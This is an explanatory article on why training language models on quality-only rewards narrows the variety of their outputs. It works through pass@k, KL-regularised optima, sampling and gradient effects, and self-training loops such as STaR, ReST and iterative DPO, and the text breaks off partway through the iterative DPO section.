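# Rewarding only answer quality when training language models, and the loss of diversity that can follow

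## Quality-only rewards and the diversity of a model's outputs

After a large language model has learned to predict text from the web and other large collections, developers commonly train it further on its own outputs. The model answers a set of prompts, a verifier or a scoring model grades the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A verifier is anything that decides whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a test suite for code or a proof checker. A scoring model is a second network fitted to people's preferences. In most versions of the method, the grade is a quality-only reward. It depends on how good a single output is and not on how that output compares with the model's others, so the hundredth copy of a correct solution gets the same reward as the first.

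Training that rewards only answer quality usually makes a model more accurate or better liked, but it can also leave the model with fewer kinds of answer. A large fall in the number of distinct outputs for the same prompt is called diversity collapse. Users often don't mind, because they wanted one correct answer and got it. But Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that variety matters for methods that draw many samples and then select or vote among them, for creative writing, and for questions on which people's values differ.

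### A model as a distribution over outputs

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability, written π(y | x), to every possible output y. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) starts from this definition, as does nearly all later work. Software gets an answer by sampling from the model's distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

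Suppose a maths problem can be solved in three ways, and a model uses them with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% and gives a wrong answer the other 20% of the time. The model's diversity on this prompt is a property of the whole distribution, so we can learn almost nothing about it from a single sample.

Training a model on its own outputs changes their spread in rounds. Each round has three steps: generate outputs for a batch of prompts, score them, and update the model. The updated model generates the outputs for the next round. Methods differ mainly in the update. Some discard the low-scoring outputs and train the model to imitate the rest, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each output according to its score. Rounds also range in size from a single small step on a few hundred outputs to a complete retraining on a new dataset.

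Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that leading models of 2026 are trained in many rounds, and gives the published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as an example. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off, used the resulting model to write and filter roughly 800,000 training examples, fine-tuned on those, and then ran reinforcement learning again. Any narrowing in the first round of reinforcement learning can therefore pass into the fine-tuning data.

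The usual objective is the expected reward, J = E[r(x, y)], which is the average score over the outputs that the model produces. If a correct output scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, J is the total probability of being correct, which is 80% in the example above. Training could raise J to 100% either by putting all the probability on the first method or by giving each of the three methods a third. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that every distribution that puts all its probability on correct outputs maximises J, however it divides that probability among them. Which of these distributions a model ends up with depends on the mechanics of sampling and updating, which tend to favour concentration.

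Graded scores leave less room for diversity than pass-or-fail ones. If one output scores slightly higher than all others, expected reward is highest when the model produces that output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

### The models and quantities involved

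The base model, π_base, is the model after pretraining and before any fine-tuning. It does little besides continue text. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate chosen example outputs. It minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the examples, which makes them more probable. People or another model may have written the examples. When they are the model's own outputs, filtered to keep only the good ones, SFT is a form of training on a quality-only reward.

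Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs: H = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x), where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is zero when one output is certain. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely outputs have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, although all four are still possible.

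The reference model, π_ref, is usually a copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning, though some developers replace it with a newer copy from time to time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty grows as the current model's distribution moves away from the reference model's. Developers subtract this penalty from the reward, so the reward for each output becomes r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where β sets the penalty's strength.

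The penalty for collapsing onto a single output is smaller when the reference model already favoured that output. If the reference model gave it a probability of 1% and training raises that to 100%, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6β. If the reference model gave it 50%, the penalty is only about 0.69β. A reference model that is already narrow also offers little variety to protect. Some recipes leave the penalty out. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with openly released weights and data, has none.

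Loss of diversity has been a problem for about as long as researchers have fine-tuned text generators with reinforcement learning, and early worry about it is part of the reason they adopted the penalty. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, worked with recurrent neural networks that composed melodies and proposed molecules. They objected that the usual way of adding reinforcement learning to a pretrained sequence model "does not encourage diversity of the generated samples", and they penalised departures from a fixed copy of the pretrained network. Ziegler and colleagues applied such a penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward fitted to human judgements, and listed acting as an entropy bonus among its several purposes. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described the KL term as deterring the model "from collapsing to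 a single mode". Korbak and colleagues called the problem "distribution collapse" and collected reports of it from translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code, the oldest dating from 2017.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Accuracy on one attempt can rise while the range of problems that a model can solve at all shrinks. The standard way to see this is to give the model several attempts. If one sample is correct with probability p, then pass@1 is p. All k independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

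pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two problems might both start at p = 0.05. After training, p might be 0.9 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

| | First problem | Second problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Pass@64 before training | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Pass@1 after training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| Pass@64 after training | about 100% | 6% | 53% |

The model's success rate on single attempts has risen ninefold. With 64 attempts, it used to solve both problems almost every time, but now it reliably solves only one. Pass@k has to be calculated from each problem's own p and then averaged. Putting the average p of 45% into the formula would give a pass@64 of practically 100% and hide the loss.

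The example's numbers are invented, but real success rates vary as widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which brought pass@k into common use, shows three programming problems that Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model, solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a probability of 0.005, an even chance of at least one success requires about 140 samples. Over the whole test set, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

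In practice p is unknown, and estimating it adds error. If an evaluator draws 64 samples and finds one correct, putting the estimate p = 1/64 into the formula gives a pass@64 of only 63.5%, even though that set of 64 contained a success. Chen and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing n samples, where n is at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no success. They used n = 200. Their results also depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied samples help only when there are many of them.

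Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, because it depends on whether any sample is correct, not on how many different correct solutions there are. The first problem in the table would have the same pass@64 whether the model could solve it in one way or five.

### What can vary

A model's outputs can differ in several ways, and one kind of diversity can change without the others. If a model is asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, two samples may both pair the numbers off (1 with 100, 2 with 99) and differ only in wording. A third may use a different method, such as quoting the general formula. A fourth may differ in its final answer by giving 5,000 instead of 5,050, which is an undesirable kind of variety because the answer is wrong. If the prompt asks whether cities should ban cars, two essays in favour may give different reasons, air quality in one and road deaths in the other,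 so they differ in meaning but share a viewpoint.

Variety in wording can even rise while variety in meaning falls. Karouzos and colleagues tracked Olmo 3 through post-training, sampling 16 outputs for each prompt. On prompts for short stories, their measure of variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the version trained to reason at length, while their measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only word sequences would therefore have shown a gain in diversity and missed the loss in meaning.

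*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examines the corresponding gap in mathematics, between how a solution is phrased and the approach it takes. It notes that recent training methods that try to preserve diversity reward variety measured by likelihood, distance between embeddings (numerical representations of text) or token overlap, none of which directly identifies the method of solution.

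A weak model makes many different mistakes, so training that removes them lowers the total variety of its outputs without doing any harm. Correct-answer diversity, the variety among correct or acceptable outputs, is therefore a more useful measure than total variety.

Diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Diversity within a prompt is the variation among repeated samples for the same request, while diversity across prompts is the variation among answers to different requests. A model that lacks diversity across prompts might write a new plot for each one but still open every story with the same sort of sentence. A model can lose one kind of diversity without losing the other, though Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduced both.

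### Model collapse is a different problem

"Model collapse", the better-known phrase because of news coverage, refers to a different problem that doesn't involve rewards. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when generated text is used indiscriminately to train later models. They distinguish an early form, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, from a late form, in which its output bears little resemblance to that distribution and often varies far less. Part of the loss comes from sampling alone, because an event with a probability below one in M will on average appear less than once in M samples, and the next model's training data will lack any event missing from the sample.

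In their main language experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10% of it, performance degraded only slightly.

Later papers have used the term "model collapse" more broadly. For *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions of it, some of them conflicting. They argue that the most alarming forecasts assume that developers delete all earlier data after each generation, which they consider unrealistic, and they call for more attention to the loss of diversity in present models.

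Unfiltered self-training changes language in more complicated ways than the word "collapse" suggests. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters for eleven generations, each time sampling 3,000 texts and fine-tuning on all of them. In GPT-2, question marks fell by 92% and passive constructions by 56%, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. The share of distinct words in each stretch of 100 rose from 89% to 98%, so a standard measure of vocabulary was again misleading. The details varied by model, and in one of the five, Pythia-1.4B, questions became more common.

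The effect of adding a selection step depends on what it selects for. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten generations on two 7-billion-parameter models under three conditions: keeping every passage, keeping a random 70%, or keeping the best 70% as judged by a larger model on tasks such as answering questions from the passage. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model each time, so that any damage could pass between generations only through the data. One measure tracked how consistently similar meanings take similar grammatical forms. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, and only the quality filter sustained it.

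That result favours selecting for quality, but it concerns consistency of form rather than diversity. *No Model Required* (2026) compares filters over six generations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Diversity fell fastest with no filter and slowest with a filter that selected text by its entropy. However, the paper also cites a 2024 finding that filtering for linguistic acceptability can make collapse worse.

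## Why rewarding quality alone narrows what a model produces

A developer can predict much of the narrowing before a run starts from the reward's scores, the strength of the KL penalty and the reference model's probabilities. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and before training the model gives correct answer A with probability 0.30, correct answer B with probability 0.10 and wrong answer C with probability 0.60. The odds of A over B are 3 to 1, and training narrows the range of correct answers if it raises those odds.

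### The distribution that training aims for

A model trained only to maximise expected reward does best by always giving the top-scoring answer, or by splitting the probability in any way among answers that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration would not help, because even a run that sampled uniformly from all possible texts would have the same optimum. They also argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation and summarisation, where one best output might seem to be enough. It lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and the single most likely output is often worse than one chosen using the whole distribution.

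With a KL penalty, the optimum is a spread of outputs instead of a single one. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, derive its maximum step by step. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so they add a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

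r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) − μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a constant that is the same for every output. The constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The optimal policy π* multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), a factor that depends only on the output's reward, and then rescales. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward factor as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

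GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the ratio between two outputs, in which Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β].

This ratio is the main tool for predicting a reward's effect. Using it means assuming that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. A run that stops early can end far from that optimum.

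### Equal rewards keep the odds the same

Suppose A and B both score 1 and C scores 0. Because A and B have equal rewards, their odds stay at 3 to 1 at any β. At β = 0.5, the optimum is 62% A, 21% B and 17% C. At β = 0.05, it is 75% A and 25% B, with C close to zero. Filtering also preserves the 3 to 1 odds. If a developer discards the wrong answers and fits the model perfectly to the rest, A gets 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and B gets 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Exact reweighting with equal rewards therefore does not narrow the mix of correct answers.

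Total entropy falls anyway. In the example it drops from 1.30 bits to 0.81 bits, while the entropy among the correct answers is 0.81 bits both before and after. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the total into three parts:

H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻.

The total entropy of a model's answers is h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻, where ρ is the model's accuracy, h(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is correct, and H⁺ and H⁻ are the entropies among correct and wrong answers. In one experiment that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, H⁻ was usually several times as large as H⁺. Higher accuracy alone then lowers the total, so falling entropy is weak evidence that a model has lost correct answers.

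Gai and colleagues show that each correct output gains probability in proportion to what it had at the start. They call this "reinforcement bias" and count it among the causes of diversity collapse. But a proportional gain leaves the paper's own measure of diversity among correct solutions unchanged, because that measure depends only on their relative shares. At β = 0.5, A gains 32 percentage points and B only 11, but both grow by the same factor, about 2.08, so the odds are still 3 to 1.

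The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper could also mislead, because they count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. If the reference model makes one correct answer a million times less likely than another, the optimum preserves that ratio, and lowering β does not help. This is a failure to broaden a model that was already narrow. Some developers have chosen the forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the current model's, in the hope of covering more answers, but it also leaves the ratio between equally rewarded outputs unchanged.

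The guarantee applies to complete outputs, not to methods of solution. For example, a model might start a problem algebraically half the time and geometrically half the time, and reach the right answer in 90% of the algebraic attempts and 60% of the geometric ones. Its correct outputs would then be 60% algebraic and 40% geometric. Filtering would therefore shift the model towards algebra, even though every correct output has the same reward.

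### Unequal rewards multiply the odds

The ratio depends exponentially on the difference in reward, so a small difference can have a huge effect. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the higher-reward output is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under the optimum, a factor of more than 10⁴³.

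Much milder settings still narrow what the model produces. If A scores 0.1 more than B and β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e² (about 7.4), from 3 to 22. The model then gives A about 96% of the time, although B is also correct and scored almost as well. With β = 1, the odds would rise only to 3.3.

B would need to score 0.055 more than A (0.05 × ln 3) to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a correction of this kind to the rewards of good outputs. They also checked the break-even formula in a simulation with two peaks, where the likelier peak had a reward of 0.75 and the less likely one had 1. By the formula, the model's preference should switch at a β of about 0.132, and the trained model did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

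Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving a model's diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective often has a narrow optimum even with the penalty. Both can be right, because the effect on diversity depends on how large the differences in reward are relative to β, the penalty's weight. Differences much smaller than β barely change the relative odds of two outputs, but if the top-scoring output leads by several times β, it can take nearly all the probability.

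Developers may not notice that they are rewarding equally acceptable answers differently. A reward model fitted to preferences outputs a real number, and two such answers will rarely get exactly the same score. Adding a small bonus for brevity or formatting to a pass-or-fail reward can also give passing answers different scores.

Verifier errors have the same effect if they affect some answers more than others. Suppose the verifier always accepts A but rejects B 10% of the time, perhaps because B uses unusual notation. B's average reward is then 0.9, and at β = 0.05 the odds again become 22 to 1. If the verifier always rejects B, the exponent is 20 instead of 2 and the odds exceed a billion to 1. An error rate that is the same for A and B does not change their odds, and a verifier that sometimes rejected only A would favour B. The effect on diversity therefore depends on whether the verifier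 is less reliable on unusual answers, which its overall error rate does not show.

The choice of reference model also matters when training runs for several rounds. If the reference model stays fixed, the optimal odds stay at 22 to 1 however many rounds follow. If the developer replaces it with the newest model after each round, every round multiplies the odds by another 7.4, so they reach 164 to 1 after two rounds and about 1,200 to 1 after three. The KL penalty is equally strong in every round, but after the first round it no longer measures distance from the original model.

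### Selecting the best outputs round after round

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a training loop with no explicit penalty or reinforcement learning. The model generates K outputs, a curator picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model trains on the picks. The motivating case is image generators such as Midjourney, which offer a user four pictures to choose from. The chosen pictures then end up in datasets for later models.

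The average of exp(reward) provably rises in every round until it reaches its maximum, and the variance of exp(reward) falls to zero. The rise in one round is at least (K − 1)/K times the current variance, divided by the maximum of exp(reward), so the guaranteed gain is larger when the outputs differ more in quality. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit, that the starting model gives some probability to outputs near that limit, that samples are unlimited, and that the model can fit any distribution.

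The loop eliminates variance in the reward, but the outputs can still vary. If the starting model gives some probability to outputs with exactly the top reward, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs. In the three-answer example, the loop ends with 75% A and 25% B if the two earn equal rewards, but with only A if A scores even slightly higher.

When K is very large, t rounds of this loop give the same result as a single KL-regularised optimisation with β = 1/t, so each extra round has the effect of weakening the KL penalty. Two rounds, for example, give the mix of 62% A, 21% B and 17% C calculated above for β = 0.5. If A scores 0.1 more than B, 20 rounds bring the odds of A over B to 22 to 1. A smaller K slows the process, because no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round.

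Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and a selection step kept 2,500 of them based on a separate image classifier's scores. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing aeroplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. That reward favours no class by design, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew more unequal over the rounds. The test shows how selection can amplify small differences in a quality score that looks neutral, though it used pictures rather than text.

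Mixing some of the original data back into each round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if curated outputs make up less than a 1/K share of the training data, the model's KL divergence from the original distribution stays below a fixed bound however long the loop runs. For example, with K = 4 and one part curated data to five parts original data, the bound is about 0.92. Average exp(reward) still ends up higher than at the start. In their second CIFAR-10 test, training on one part filtered pictures to two parts real ones kept the classes roughly even, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

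Mixing in original data also guarantees rare answers a minimum share. If five-sixths of the data are original, B can never fall below five-sixths of its original 10%. But if the original data come from the starting model, the same limit keeps C, the wrong answer, from falling below 50%. Mixing works best when the data added back are both varied and good.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to curators who disagree with one another and choose inconsistently. For finite K, the share of original data has to exceed 1 − 1/K, which is the same threshold in another form. Above this threshold, the loop converges to the same distribution from any starting point, and small changes in the rewards change that distribution only slightly.

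Without original data, the loop still converges, but a tiny change in the rewards can alter where it ends. In the example, the loop settles at 75% A and 25% B when their rewards are equal, but at 100% B when B's reward is 0.001 higher. Meeting the threshold for original data guarantees stability, but a loop with less may also be stable.

### What a limited number of samples misses

All the results so far assume that training takes account of every possible output. In practice, each round scores a handful of samples per prompt, and a correct answer that doesn't turn up in the sample earns nothing. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. In their model, every output starts with an estimated reward of 0, the developer draws N samples from the base model, and any correct output among them gets an estimated reward of 1. An output with probability p turns up at least once with probability

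1 − (1 − p)^N,

so answers that are already common are more likely to gain.

With eight samples, the developer misses B 43% of the time (0.9⁸) and A only 6% of the time (0.7⁸). The chance of finding A but not B is 41%, against 4% for B but not A. When the samples include A but not B, the update lowers B's probability as if B were wrong, even though the verifier would have given both answers full marks. At β = 0.5, A rises from 30% to 76%, B falls from 10% to about 3%, and the odds of A over B reach 22 to 1, while strict filtering would remove B entirely.

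Together, these chances consistently favor A. Suppose the developer filters using the estimated rewards and restores the 3-to-1 ratio whenever both answers appear. A's share of the correct probability then rises from 75% to 82% in a single round, averaged over the cases where at least one correct answer appears.

Drawing more samples helps with moderately rare answers. With 32 samples, the chance of missing B is only 3%. But an answer with a probability of 0.001 would still be missed 97% of the time. A language model can write a correct solution in a vast number of ways, most of them individually improbable. Differential smoothing, one of Gai and colleagues' remedies, raises the reward for correct outputs to which the model assigns low probability.

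The theorem assumes a pass-or-fail reward and an exact solution of the KL-regularised problem for the estimated rewards. It also treats each output separately. In a real network, making one solution more likely usually makes similar ones more likely too, so a correct answer missing from the sample can still gain probability if it resembles one that was sampled.

### How gradient steps favour common answers

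Reinforcement learning algorithms take many small steps that raise expected reward instead of calculating π* directly. These steps can reduce the variety of correct answers a model produces, even when all correct answers earn the same reward and samples are unlimited.

To see why, suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and the model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, π(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z). The slope of expected reward J with respect to one answer's logit is

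∂J/∂z_y = π(y) [r(y) − J].

The bracketed term is the same for A and B when they have equal rewards, but the probability multiplying it is three times as large for A. At the start J = 0.4, so the slopes are 0.18 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.24 for C. A gradient step raises A's logit three times as much as B's because the model produces A, and so reinforces it, three times as often. Exact reweighting would raise both logits by the same amount.

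Following these steps without a KL penalty, and making each one very small, gives the following path.

| Accuracy | A | B | C | Odds of A over B | B under exact reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 | 10% |
| 70% | 58% | 12% | 30% | 4.6 | 17.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 | 22.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 | 24.75% |

B becomes slightly more common at first, then declines as A becomes more common. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, B is back to its initial probability, although the verifier has accepted it every time. At 99%, it is less than half as likely as before training. A KL penalty would eventually bring the odds back towards 3 to 1, which is the optimum for equal rewards, but its effect is weak when β is small. A remedy called inverse probability scaling divides the reward by the output's probability to cancel the factor in front of the bracket.

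The calculation treats the three answers as independent, but a language model produces them all using shared parameters. The table therefore shows the direction of the effect but does not predict how a particular model will behave.

### Narrowing after the model is fully accurate

Once every answer is correct, all the rewards equal J and the average gradient is zero. But noise can continue to narrow the mix of answers, because each training step is based on only a few random samples.

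Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a version of this narrowing for a planning task. A small transformer writes a path between two nodes of a network, one node at a time, and gets a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. They measure how far the model's choice of next node is from a uniform choice among the valid ones. Under policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) without a KL penalty, the expected distance never falls from one training step to the next. The theorem assumes that the model's choice depends only on the current node and the target, and that it has already stopped choosing invalid nodes.

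In one experiment, a one-layer transformer first learned to imitate random paths through a network of 100 nodes and was then trained with reinforcement learning. After it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced just one path for each pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs also began to decline as diversity disappeared, so in this case the narrowing reduced the model's ability to generalise.

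A KL penalty preserved more paths but limited training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps a valid but initially rare step from disappearing, but also from becoming common. The penalty therefore helps a base model that is already capable and hinders a weak one.

One study compared policy gradient with Q-learning, which learns a value for each possible next step. When the reward also covered individual steps, all valid next steps converged to the same value and the model kept using a variety of paths. But when only the finished path was rewarded, Q-learning failed almost completely at the task.

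Suppose that, of the three answers, C has gone and the model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. Two random answers then differ 37.5% of the time. Each training round draws four answers and moves A's probability a tenth of the way towards A's share of that sample. On average, that share equals A's current probability, so A's expected probability stays at 75%. But the expected chance of two answers differing falls by 0.25% of its current value each round, reaching about 3% after 1,000 rounds. Most runs end up giving A nearly every time, and roughly a quarter end up giving B nearly every time. With 40 answers per round instead of four, the expected chance of two answers differing would still be about 29% after 1,000 rounds.

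Huang and colleagues call this process variance accumulation and argue that it helps explain the loss of diversity in long reinforcement learning runs. They first show that an ideal update with pass-or-fail rewards preserves the distribution over correct answers, so any change in it must come from how real updates differ from the ideal. They then study a simplified loop in which a model repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on all of them. The expected change in the model's parameters is zero at every step, but expected entropy falls. It falls by at least an amount that grows with the square of the step size and shrinks as the number of samples increases, as in the example above.

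Their proof requires entropy to be concave (to curve downwards) along every possible update, so that equal moves in opposite directions lower it on average. With two answers and training that adjusts their log-odds directly, this holds only while the likelier answer's probability is below about 82%. Wang and colleagues' theorem avoids this condition by measuring distance from a uniform choice, which curves the same way throughout, but it applies to a much simpler model.

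In an experiment with a reversed reward, Huang and colleagues gave every answer −1, so that training lowered the probability of whatever the model had just produced. The average update is still zero, so the theory predicts that expected entropy will fall here too, even though common answers are pushed down most often. Entropy should usually rise slightly, but rare, large drops should outweigh those rises. Entropy in a 1.7-billion-parameter model followed that pattern.

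The evidence for full reinforcement learning is less direct. Subtracting the average reward from each answer's reward is a standard way to make updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, which included a 360-million-parameter model trained on school maths problems, runs that did this lost less entropy and reached a similar reward on the training set. This supports the idea that noise contributes to the loss of entropy, but the experiments used small models and a single random seed. They also don't separate the effect of noise from the effect of the gradient's tendency to favour common answers, which is present in the same runs until the model is fully accurate.

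## Retraining on a model's own correct answers over several rounds

A developer can train on a quality-only reward without a reinforcement learning algorithm. The developer samples answers from the model, discards the bad ones, fine-tunes the model on the rest and repeats. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, this loop would preserve the relative proportions of equally rewarded answers. In practice, developers keep a few examples per problem and train on them for many steps, which can narrow the model's outputs even when every correct answer earns the same reward. Later loops mostly adapt four procedures from 2022 to 2024.

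### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, worked with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and mostly needed only problems with known final answers. Each round of their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, has five steps:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples and a new problem, and have it write a rationale (its reasoning steps) and an answer.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer is correct.
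3. If the answer is wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. Keep the new rationale if it reaches the correct answer, but delete the hint from the training example.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on everything kept.
5. Use the fine-tuned model to generate the next round's rationales.

Without hints, the model learns nothing from the problems it fails and eventually stops solving new ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, hints raised the share of problems used for training from 70% to 87% and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

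Hints let the model learn from more problems, but they don't give it more solutions to each problem. STaR uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so it keeps at most one rationale per problem. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures instead of giving hints, but the resulting models were worse because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning. Checking only the final answer can't detect faulty reasoning, and even a random guess on a five-option question passes 20% of the time.

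### ReST and ReST-EM

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop to translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, using a reward model that gives graded scores. In the Grow step, the current model translates each source sentence several times, and the developer adds these translations to the original data. In the Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on the translations that score above a threshold. Each further Improve step fine-tunes the resulting model again with a higher threshold, for example 0.7, then 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The last model generates the data for the next Grow step.

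A threshold turns a graded score into a pass-or-fail one. With a threshold of 0.9, translations scoring 0.91 and 0.99 count equally, but raising it to 0.95 removes the first from the data. Early Improve steps can therefore keep a mix of good translations that later steps, with higher thresholds, remove.

On a German–English benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 out of 100 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. Gulcehre and colleagues did not measure diversity directly, but picking the best of several generated translations raised the reward further, so the model's outputs still varied in quality.

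*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ReST-EM. In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 to each programming problem in APPS. Each solution passes or fails a correctness check, and the developer keeps at most ten correct ones per problem. The developer then retrains from the base model on these solutions, without the human-written ones.

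Retraining over several rounds helped on MATH. The larger of the two models reached 41.9% in the third round, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems.

### Iterative DPO

Filtering throws away wrong answers, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) also learns from them. It trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Its loss comes from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

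r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, sets the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ at σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The unknown Z cancels, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)]).

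If training starts from the reference model, the DPO loss is initially log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred output's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.63. Halving the preferred output's probability and dividing the rejected one's by eight gives the same loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. DPO can therefore make a correct solution less likely, and the lost probability goes to outputs outside the pair, which may be right or wrong.

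*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss to train the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-2-70B-Chat over several rounds. In each round, the current model writes 30 solutions per problem, and the developer uses an answer key to separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. The developer adds a human-written solution to the correct set, skips any problem that has no wrong solutions, and forms ten pairs for each remaining problem. Training then continues from the current model, which also serves as the reference model.

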